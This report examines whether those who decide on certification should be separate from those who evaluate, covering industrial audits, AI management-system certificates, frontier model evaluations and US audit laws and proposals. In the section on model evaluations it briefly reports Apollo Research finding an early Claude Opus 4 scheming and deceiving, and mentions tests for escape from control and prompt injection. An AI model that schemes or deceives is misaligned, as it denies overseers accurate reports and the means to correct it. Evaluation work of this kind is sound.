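Admittedly, the regulator making the decisions believed that the audits were unreliable and reviewed most of them only as a formality. A more careful reader would surely have noticed how many readings sat just below the limit, but someone would still have had to go back and measure to find out which plants were actually over it.

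### Who pays, and who has been there before

Studies of other private inspectors suggest something similar, though most rely on correlations. A 2016 study by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when one of the auditors had audited the factory before.

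Credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest, since many take payment from the companies whose debt they rate. In a 2011 study summarised by Duflo and colleagues, Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies gave to the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

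Griffin and Tang compared the business-oriented ratings team and the internal surveillance team within a single agency, so their study is more relevant to separating the decision from the evaluation. The surveillance team judged a complex debt product more accurately, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. This suggests that a second group within one firm can reach a better judgement than the first, even though the same clients pay for both. Investors benefit only if the firm acts on that judgement.

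There is also evidence on long relationships from China, where the partners who sign a company's audit must step down after five years. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied audit adjustments, which are corrections that auditors make to a company's draft accounts. Zhang told Singapore Management University that an adjustment indicates that the auditor has found and corrected an error. Adjustments were more frequent in the old partner's last year and in the new partner's first. ACCA (2018), a British accountants' association, reports Zhang's conclusion that long relationships may undermine audit quality, and says the research suggests that changing the partner can help even if the firm stays the same.

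The increase in the old partner's last year came before the new partner arrived. The old partner may have taken more care because a successor would soon see the work. An evaluator who expects a strict decision-maker might also take more care. However, a certification decision-maker usually only reads about a completed evaluation, while a new audit partner leads the next one.

### PIP breast implants and the Boeing 737 MAX

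Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French maker of breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, approved its quality system under European law. PIP secretly filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. In its 2017 ruling on the case, the EU's Court of Justice recorded that TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. In that time it never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

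PIP chose and paid its certifier, but the most obvious gap was the lack of evidence independent of the manufacturer. Even if someone at TÜV Rheinland with no loyalty to the auditors had read the file, they would have found documents describing the approved gel. Testing an implant from a hospital in a laboratory, or checking what PIP was buying, could have exposed the fraud. The court held that the law of the time did not generally require such checks, although a certifier had to act on evidence that a product might not comply.

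The Boeing 737 MAX involved a different kind of dependence, because Boeing employees assessed parts of their own company's aircraft. They did so as representatives of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approved the aircraft in 2017. US law allows the FAA to delegate much of the work of checking a design to the manufacturer. The design included a flight-control function called MCAS, and a fault in a single sensor could make it repeatedly push the nose down. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not fully understand the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements about how MCAS worked.

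In this case Boeing employed the evaluators, so they were not independent of it. The FAA, which made the decision, was a government agency that did not depend on Boeing's fees, so in that respect the decision was more independent than ISO/IEC 17065 requires. That independence did not help the FAA when it lacked information that Boeing had. Aviation was also one of the more closely supervised industries. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares nine auditing systems, describes public bodies in aviation as heavily involved in developing audits, collecting evidence and judging it.

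### What a direct test would need

Stein and colleagues propose treating the collection and the judging of evidence as separate steps in AI audits too, and recommend who should do each. They also warn that auditors chosen by the company they audit may be lenient so that it will choose them again. But they studied how auditing systems are organised and did not measure whether the systems worked.

Certification bodies could test the rule with files they already have. A certifier could count how often the decision-maker disagreed with the evaluators' recorded opinion, and have an outside laboratory test a random sample of the products to see who was right. If the decision-maker and evaluators almost never disagreed, the separate decision would be correcting few errors at that stage, although it might still make evaluators more careful. Measuring that effect would require a trial in which some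 evaluators knew their own opinion would be final.

Until someone runs such a test, the case for separating the decision from the evaluation rests mostly on reasoning. That reasoning is most convincing for mistakes that show up in the file, such as a missing test, though the American inspection reports suggest that a reviewer needs enough time and knowledge to find them. Nobody has counted the errors that a separate decision prevents, so the evidence does not show that separation is useless. The evidence also gives no reason to expect a separate decision-maker to detect false evidence without some way to check it against the product.

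## Which audits of AI companies does the requirement cover today?

The requirement to separate certification decisions from evaluation applies to the certificates that some AI companies already hold from accredited certifiers. These certificates cover how a company manages its work on AI. As of December 2026, no accredited scheme appears to certify a frontier model itself. The most informative outside tests of these models end in a report, and the developer decides whether to release the model.

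The main outside checks differ in what they cover and in who reaches the conclusion:

| Check | What it covers | Result | Who reaches the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | How an organisation manages its AI work | Certificate | Someone at the certifier who did not carry out the audit |
| AIUC-1 certification | One AI agent, as a company uses it | Certificate | The company that owns the scheme and also runs the tests |
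| SOC 2 examination | A company's controls over its information systems | Opinion | The accounting firm that examined the controls |
| Model evaluation | What a model can do or how it behaves | Report | The evaluators on the results, the developer on release |

### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation follows when it develops or uses AI. In January, Anthropic (2025) described itself as one of the first frontier developers to obtain a certificate. Schellman Compliance, the certification business of the American audit firm Schellman, issued it. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits Schellman, so the people who decided to certify Anthropic should be different from those who audited it.

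Amazon and Microsoft, which also train AI models, hold certificates for particular services. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, obtained an accredited certificate from Schellman for four services (AWS, 2024). One of them is Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude. The certificate covers how Amazon manages Bedrock but does not cover how Anthropic trained Claude.

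Microsoft has a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, and also lets customers read the audit report. This is not a full list of certificate holders, and a certificate for one service is not evidence about the company's other AI work.

In the first stage of the audit, auditors examine the company's documents and the design of its system. In the second, they check whether the system works in practice. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, a certificate lasts three years, with further audits during that time. AWS reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, ended with no findings.

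LRQA, a British certifier, normally makes two visits before it can "recommend approval", according to its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*. The word "recommend" fits the rule that someone other than the auditors grants the certificate.

A company can also obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a certifier that is not accredited for this standard. Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* states that the firm is accredited for information security certification but not yet for AI management systems, so any ISO/IEC 42001 certificate it issued would be unaccredited. Such a certifier may well keep its auditors out of the certification decision, but no accreditation body would check that it did.

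By contrast, BSI (2026) has accreditation to certify against ISO/IEC 42001 from three national bodies: ANAB, UKAS in Britain and RvA in the Netherlands.

### Why the certificate does not cover the model

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, choose controls, check that the controls work and correct any failures. It does not limit a model's capabilities. The company decides which risks to accept, as long as it follows the required steps in deciding.

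Suppose a developer's procedure is to test each new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks and have a senior manager approve the results before release. An auditor can ask to see the test records and the approval. If nobody ran the tests, or the manager never saw the results, the auditor has found a nonconformity. But if the tests revealed a dangerous ability and the manager recorded reasons for releasing the model anyway, the developer may still have followed its procedure.

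Anthropic's announcement listed testing "to verify systems behave as intended" as part of its certified system. The certificate is evidence that Anthropic had arrangements for such tests, but it does not show which models passed or how demanding the tests were.

It is also hard to connect the certificate to a particular model, because a new model does not need a new certificate. A certificate from January 2025 can last until January 2028, and Anthropic has released several generations of models since it obtained its certificate. Later audits may cover how the company handled some of those models.

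Companies sometimes describe their models as certified anyway. When IBM released its Granite 4.0 models in October 2025, it called them the first open models (models that anyone can download) to receive ISO 42001 certification. The auditors had examined how IBM develops its models, but a customer could easily have read the claim as a judgement on the models themselves.

### AIUC-1 certification for AI agents

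In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance, launched a certificate for AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions for their users, such as browsing websites, running code or making purchases. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) explains that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how an organisation governs AI as a whole, and AIUC-1 a specific agent in use.

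The accounting firm KPMG obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for aIQ Capture, a platform it developed itself (KPMG, 2026). The platform went through more than 900 tests, including tests for hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact) and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the system will read).

AIUC first looks for gaps in the client's safeguards and helps the client close them, then runs the technical tests. An outside audit firm examines the client's policies and records and writes a report. According to Sensiba, one such firm, the report goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate. The certificate lasts 12 months, with new technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, a company that sells AI customer service agents.

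AIUC grants the certificate, and the auditors work for other organisations. This would be a stronger separation than ISO's standards require if the auditors gathered all the evidence, but AIUC gathers part of it itself. Schellman (2026), the first firm that AIUC authorised as an auditor, describes AIUC as both conducting the technical evaluations and issuing certification. ISO/IEC 17065 would allow this if different people at AIUC did the two jobs, but Schellman does not say whether they do.

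It is also unclear how much AIUC decides once it has the auditor's report. Schellman describes the audit as the step that determines whether the client conforms to AIUC-1. If AIUC normally accepts that conclusion without examining it, the auditors are in effect also making the certification decision.

AIUC's help with closing gaps would be a bigger problem under ISO/IEC 17065. Schellman says AIUC helps clients develop operational practices, policies and technical implementation, which sounds like the consultancy the standard forbids.

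The outside auditors do face a restriction of this kind. According to a consultancy's listing on AWS's online marketplace, the AIUC-1 auditor, which writes the audit report, may not also help the client prepare. However, the organisation that issues the certificate has already worked on the client's safeguards.

Accreditation also means something different for AIUC-1 than for ISO certification. Schellman announced that it was the first "accredited" auditor for AIUC-1, but Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC itself, not an outside accreditation body, accredits the auditors.

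BSI's page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* lists its three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 among the reasons to choose BSI. A reader could easily miss that those accreditations are for a different standard from AIUC-1, and that BSI audits only the client's operational controls for AIUC-1.

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, is most concerned that AIUC writes the requirements, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Its founders reply that AIUC would bear the losses on certified agents, which gives it a reason to be strict. That seems right for the agents it insures, but the incentive is weaker for agents it certifies without insuring and for harms its policies do not cover.

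The client also decides which agent to submit to AIUC for certification and which tools and data to include, because, as Zeltser notes, AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". A buyer would need to know whether the certificate covers the agent it plans to use, including the version of the underlying model.

### Pairing AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination

In October 2026 AIUC announced a joint offering with the accountants' institute AICPA. It combines AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination, according to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). Desai's firm sells both services. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

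In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant tests a company's controls against AICPA's criteria for security and related matters. Umesh (2026) reported in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that AICPA has opened a public consultation on revising the criteria, so they may soon change.

A company that buys the pair therefore receives an opinion on its controls from the accounting firm and a certificate for the agent from AIUC. Only the second is a certification, so using that word for the whole package is misleading. The certification rule does not apply to the opinion, because the accountant who leads the examination is also responsible for its conclusion.

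An opinion can be more informative than a certificate, which alone shows only that the client passed. The accountant can qualify an opinion, and a full SOC 2 report describes the tests and any controls that failed them, so customers can judge whether those failures matter.

Fieldguide, which makes AI agents for auditors and consultants, holds an AIUC-1 certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report (Fieldguide, 2026). For a Type 2 report, an accountant tests how the controls worked over a period, usually several months. Of the three, only AIUC-1 routinely involves attacking the agent to see how it behaves.

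Three documents like these may not come from three separate firms. Schellman is an accounting firm, an accredited certifier and an AIUC-1 auditor, and it advertises that clients can meet several requirements through a single assessor. This probably saves the client time, but it also makes each client worth more to the assessor. Having a separate decision-maker inside the same firm does little to remove the resulting pressure to keep the client.

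### Model evaluations by METR, Apollo Research and the UK government

Several organisations test frontier models without issuing certificates. METR, an American nonprofit, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own, and assesses what dangers might follow. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for signs that a model deceives the people using or training it. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests models for dangerous abilities and tries to get round their safeguards.

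Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4 shows how little formal power these evaluators have. Apollo found that an early version of the model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing that version, even internally. Anthropic published this advice in May 2025 in the model's system card, the document that reports a developer's safety tests. Anthropic released a later version, which it had trained further. The advice may well have influenced Anthropic, but Anthropic judged for itself whether the later version had improved enough.

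When METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it judged that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the ways METR had considered, such as by greatly speeding up AI research or escaping human control. METR went beyond reporting test results by interpreting them and giving an overall view. In certification terms, though, its conclusion resembles the opinion that evaluators may add to their file before someone else decides whether to certify. OpenAI had not committed to withholding GPT-5 if METR concluded otherwise.

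Testing a model is also separate from classifying it. OpenAI's safety framework sets levels for dangerous abilities, and the highest is "Critical". Suppose the UK AI Security Institute found that a new OpenAI model could break into a well-protected company network without human help. The institute could publish the result and add that it believes the model meets the definition of "Critical" for cybersecurity.

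But OpenAI wrote that definition and would decide whether the model met it and which safeguards to add. The institute's view would be valuable, because the institute would have its own evidence and does not profit from sales of the model. However, it could not change the classification or stop the release.

Such a test might also not be enough for a certification decision about the released product. Evaluators sometimes test a model with its safeguards switched off, which is a reasonable way to find out what it is capable of, but a certifier would also need to know how well the safeguards work.

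OpenAI separates evaluation from decision internally. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. This looks much like evaluation, review and decision in ISO/IEC 17065. The executives who decide have not run the tests, so they would satisfy the rule on separate decisions, although they also run the company that wants to sell the model.

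More outside assessments are likely, but they do not have to result in a certificate. In September 2026 the White House released an accord that calls on AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai objects that the accord does not define who qualifies or what independence requires, so developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

### Why no accredited scheme certifies a frontier model

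The UK government's 2025 roadmap left certification of AI products out of its plans, noting only that its proposals would complement a certification regime "should a regime emerge". ISO/IEC 42007, the planned guidance for such schemes, is still in preparation.

Certifiers already test AI systems in other ways. BSI offers a service that examines a client's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that an AI system performs as intended. According to the roadmap, a certificate based on this kind of work might come later.

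Most of the roadmap concerns the firms that assess AI, not the developers. The government considered accrediting these firms and, separately, certifying their methods, such as a procedure for testing a model's performance. It called both options promising but judged that the market was not mature enough for either.

Accrediting assessment firms was difficult because their services vary so much that one set of requirements was unlikely to fit them all, and because there were few standards for accredited firms to certify against. The government thought accredited certification of the firms' own management systems might be the most feasible step in the near term. It noted that UKAS was still piloting accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. At least one certifier, BSI, has since moved past the pilot stage.

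The government had more objections to certifying methods. Assessors often combine several methods to suit a client, which makes it hard to certify each one. Certification can also be slow and expensive. The roadmap cites the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, under which certification took six months to a year on average. Small assessment firms might not be able to afford a similar process.

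Best practice was also still developing, so a certificate could make people think there was a consensus when there was none. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. A method might also be harder for its owner to improve once it was certified.

Some of these objections also apply to certifying a frontier model. Cost is probably the least serious, since the largest developers could afford a long assessment. Speed matters more, because a developer may replace a model before a year-long process ends. Repeating tests every three months, as AIUC does, would help keep a certificate current, but someone would still need to decide when a changed model needs a new certificate.

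The lack of consensus is harder to overcome. A certifier needs a written requirement to judge a model against, and each frontier developer still largely writes its own requirements for the most dangerous abilities.

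## Do US laws and proposals on frontier AI require a separate decision-maker?

No US law on frontier AI appears to require a separate decision-maker, and neither does the main federal bill. Illinois is the only state to require outside audits of frontier developers, and under its law the lead auditor signs the report. Under the federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the lead auditor would also sign the report. In September 2026 six companies promised at the White House to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but their accord does not specify who should reach the conclusion.

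None of these audits ends in a certificate, so strictly there is no certification decision to separate from the evaluation. But each audit ends in a conclusion about the developer, and the rules could require someone outside the audit team to approve that conclusion.

The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of audit. For the largest developers, it would add assessments by independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies that the government licenses.

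| Audit | Who audits | What independence means | Who reaches the conclusion | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | A third party the developer hires | No financial interest either way, and no pay tied to results | The lead auditor signs | Read a redacted report, seek penalties |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (proposed) | A third party the developer hires | As in Illinois | The lead auditor signs | Seek penalties or a court order |
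| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (proposed) | A licensed IVO the developer hires | Independence from the AI industry, with details left to regulations | The IVO's lead assessment partner signs | Order another assessment, or suspend a model if the risk is imminent |
| White House accord (voluntary) | An outside auditor or evaluator | No definition | Not specified | No enforcement mechanism |

### The Illinois audit

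Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Like earlier laws in California and New York, the act requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Illinois added a yearly audit requirement, which starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

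The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the law on safety frameworks, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The auditor must also recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. The law does not define "internal controls", so the first auditors have a lot of freedom to decide how much to examine.

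As with ISO/IEC 42001, a developer that ran its safety tests on time could comply even if the tests were too easy. The framework has to cover the subjects the law lists, but the company largely decides how demanding to make it.

The independence rules are mostly about money. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The report must also address any conflicts of interest. The auditor's ordinary fee does not count as a forbidden interest, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

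These rules would exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer or earned a bonus for a favourable report. But the developer still chooses whom to hire, so the auditor still has an interest in being hired again next year.

### Why the lead auditor signs

The Illinois arrangement resembles a financial audit, where the engagement partner is responsible for the opinion. ISO/IEC 17065 would instead bar the lead auditor from making the certification decision.

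A good argument for the Illinois version is that the lead auditor knows which records the developer was slow to produce and which answers sounded rehearsed, and much of this may never reach the file. A signature also makes clear who is to blame for a bad audit, whereas if one person evaluates and another decides, each can say that they relied on the other.

The disadvantage is the self-review threat, since nobody else has to agree that the evidence is good enough.

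Reaching the conclusion also takes more judgement than applying a pass mark. According to Morrison Foerster, the question is whether the developer has substantially complied or has deviated in material ways. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a safety test that finished two days after release was a material deviation or a minor one. An evaluator who has spent months with the developer's staff might well decide this differently from a colleague who has not.

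It is unclear whether Illinois audits will include anything like the engagement quality review in financial auditing. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the AICPA's standards, which give each firm some discretion over which engagements need a quality review. An accounting firm might therefore appoint a reviewer for a client as prominent as a frontier developer.

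Other auditors may not have this habit. The law requires technical expertise in frontier model safety, which some small research organisations have and many accounting firms lack. There are also no comparably settled standards for auditing an AI safety framework, so a research organisation could decide for itself whether anyone outside the team should read the report before the lead auditor signs it.

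### What Illinois can do with the report

The developer receives the full report and decides what to redact. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It then sends the redacted version to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must also publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website.

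DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so the attorney general might be able to obtain it in an investigation. But an official who doubted the auditor's conclusion would at first have only the version that the developer had redacted.

If the auditor finds that the developer broke the law, there is no certificate to withdraw. The developer has to publish the finding and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat. The largest developers probably care less about these fines than about the publicity, which depends on how much of the finding remains after redaction.

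### The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. The bill would require yearly compliance audits of "large" frontier developers, defined as companies that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI.

The audit is similar to the one in Illinois. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The report must list everyone who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and the auditor's procedures for managing those conflicts. It must also carry the lead auditor's signature "certifying the results of the audit". "Certifying" here means vouching for the results, since the auditor grants no certificate.

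Under the bill, a developer may not hire an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other". The bill's definitions do not include "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term covers consultancy. An AI safety firm that designed a developer's safeguards last year, has been paid and holds no shares in the developer might therefore qualify as the auditor, provided that the report discloses the conflict. ISO/IEC 17065 would bar the same firm from certifying those safeguards.

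Federal officials would have somewhat more information than officials in Illinois, though the bill's wording is confusing. One paragraph gives the government a redacted copy of the audit report, while another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create. If the second paragraph applies to audit reports, as it appears to, at least one official could check what the developer had removed.

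### Assessments by licensed IVOs

The bill would also require a second, more ambitious audit for "very large" frontier developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Nothing in the sections on the two audits prevents one organisation from doing both.

The IVO judges whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, a judgment the compliance audit leaves largely to the developer. They are adequate if they reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model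 escaping its developer's control.

This requirement is much looser than a temperature limit for a smoke alarm. Two honest assessors could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model's benefits to medical research outweigh a small chance of it helping with a weapon. A second opinion is more valuable when the conclusion depends so much on who reaches it.

The IVO also chooses much of its own method. To get a licence, it submits a plan setting out its benchmarks, its metrics and how it will follow up on faults. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only if every part of the plan is adequate, and can take advice from expert panels. This official would therefore do some of the work of both an accreditation body and a scheme owner.

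The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to show "adequate independence from the artificial intelligence industry". This requirement is broader than the one for compliance auditors, which concerns only the developer under audit. An IVO that got most of its money from one developer might be unable to assess that developer's competitors. Regulations would set most of the details, including what IVOs must report about their funding and how they must check their own staff and leadership. The section on IVOs does not repeat the ban on tying pay to results, so the regulations would presumably have to add it.

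The bill is stricter than ISO/IEC 17065 about who may gather the evidence. An IVO may subcontract part of an assessment, but the subcontractor must meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the IVO. ISO/IEC 17065 lets a certifier use the client's own laboratory if the certifier manages the work properly.

### How an IVO would reach its conclusion

The IVO would report at least every six months. Its lead assessment partner, "or equivalent responsible official", would sign each report to confirm that it is accurate and omits nothing material, and that the IVO was qualified and free from conflicts of interest. The IVO would send the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer should not be able to negotiate the wording before the government sees it.

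The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO which recommended changes it has made or plans to make. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a written opinion on whether those changes are enough, and the lead partner signs this opinion too. The developer sends the opinion to the Under Secretary as part of its response, which is due 30 days after the developer receives the report.

The bill therefore does not separate assessment from conclusion. One person could lead the assessment, recommend changes, judge whether the developer's response was adequate and sign both documents. The lead partner would then be judging changes they had helped to choose, and if those changes were inadequate, the partner's own recommendations might be at fault. ISO/IEC 17065 would require someone else to make that final judgement.

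The phrase "or equivalent responsible official" may leave room for an IVO to have someone outside the assessment team sign. Under the bill, the Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments, so a regulation could require a separate decision-maker without any change to the bill. Seven days would be a tight deadline for someone who had never seen the file, so a separate decision-maker would need to start reading before the developer's response arrived.

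The bill relies more on the threat of losing a licence to keep IVOs honest. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fail to achieve adequate mitigation. The IVO can avoid this by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended adequate changes, and that the failure occurred because the developer did not make them. An IVO that suspected a problem would therefore have good reason to record it in writing.

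This incentive works only if the failure is discovered, which may take years for a rare kind of catastrophe. The bill also protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except those over deaths and serious injuries caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct. Plaintiffs would have to prove the misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that was only careless would mainly risk losing its licence and reputation.

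### Who could overrule an IVO?

The Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". The bill does not require a different IVO to do it, though the Under Secretary could presumably insist on one. A new assessment by a second IVO could be a stronger check than a separate decision based on the original file, because the second IVO could interview staff and test the model again. The back-checks in Gujarat were similar, but they were routine. An IVO that expected a repeat assessment only after a scandal would have less reason to be careful.

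The IVO's conclusion would not by itself stop a release. The section on IVOs lets the government seek penalties of up to $1 million a day from a developer that refuses access or fails to submit its response. It sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation, though regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a referral or the Under Secretary's agreement.

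In an emergency, the Secretary would thus make the binding decision without having taken part in the assessment or depending on the developer's fees. The Federal Aviation Administration was in a similar position with the Boeing 737 MAX, but the Secretary could at least hear from an IVO with access to the developer's records and staff.

OpenAI, one of the companies the bill would regulate, supports it, but it remains a proposal as of December 2026. The privacy association IAPP reported on 30 September that President Trump opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

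### Connecticut, Virginia, California and New York

Some states are also considering IVOs, and Connecticut has opted for a pilot with up to five. The pilot would be a good opportunity to try a separate decision-maker. Some IVOs could let their lead assessors sign the conclusion while others assign it to a colleague, and the state could record how often the colleague disagrees with the lead assessor. Five organisations would be too few to settle whether separation helps, but even a few documented disagreements would be useful.

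A new Virginia law, SB 384, directs officials to study whether an IVO system is feasible and what effects it would have, according to DLA Piper.

California considered a related system in SB 813, which failed. The bill would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over harm. Refusing certification could have denied a developer that protection, so it would have mattered who inside the body made the decision and whether that person had also run the tests.

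California's enacted law, SB 53, does not require audits, and neither does New York's RAISE Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls the audit requirement the Illinois law's most significant departure from the other two. California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the developers decide how much outside testing to commission and what to do about the results.

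### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its text, which Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, such as hacking. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives everyone's reports.

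The outsider assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". Each company designs its own controls, so a company with undemanding ones could still receive a favourable report, as it could in Illinois.

"Auditor or evaluator" also covers two different jobs. An accounting firm could examine records of the monitoring, while a research organisation could try to make the model misbehave and check whether the monitoring detected it. Hiring either would satisfy the text, but a company would learn much more by hiring both.

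The board committee is the nearest thing in the accord to a separate decision-maker. Its members would not have carried out the assessment, and they are supposed to see that the company deals with any problems. But they are directors of the company under audit, so in ISO's terms their decision would be first-party, even if they were independent of the company's managers. The accord does not require the auditor's firm to have someone who did not work on the assessment approve its conclusion.

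### An external auditor by 31 December

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on some. SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI. The companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also announce by then how they plan to introduce technical controls. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have their board committees meet by that date.

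A company may hire its auditor a month before it has written the standards the auditor is supposed to check. The auditor might use the time to learn how the company works, but if the company asks for help writing the standards, the auditor will later be judging its own advice.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have not agreed on when the auditors must finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The commitments are also voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reported that the White House had announced no way to enforce it.

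### The missing definition of independence

The accord calls the auditor, the assessments and the board committee "independent" without defining the word. Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, made this her main objection in Fortune in November. She describes a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls, later agrees to a narrow assessment of them and then issues a favourable report. The accord does not rule this out, and customers could mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system.

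She proposes that assessors disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and explain their methods. She also says they should be able to stand by a finding when the developer disputes it or tries to narrow the assessment. Her proposals include independent quality review, in which a second person would check the work, but she does not ask for a separate decision-maker.

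Desai's firm, Schellman, sells the kind of accredited AI audit that these rules would favour, so it would probably gain business if the White House adopted them. Her description of the gap is still correct, as the text of the accord shows.

Another auditor made a similar case a few days later in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible audit market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. This is also an argument from self-interest, but the danger is real, as the underpriced audits in Gujarat showed.

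Anthropic has begun to fill the gap itself. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out criteria that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The criterion on operational dependence goes beyond the financial rules in Illinois and could exclude, for example, an evaluator that needs the developer's help to do its other work.

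Anthropic has started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants evaluators to share their evidence and "reasoned conclusions", so the same organisation would do the assessment and reach the conclusion. METR could still ask someone outside the team to approve its findings before publication, but neither the accord nor Anthropic's listed criteria would require this. The other five companies are free to define independence less strictly.

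## What does European Union law require of those who assess AI?

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems are those that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, such as software that recognises faces. Some of them need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that an EU country designates to assess products. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, neither need nor receive this certificate.

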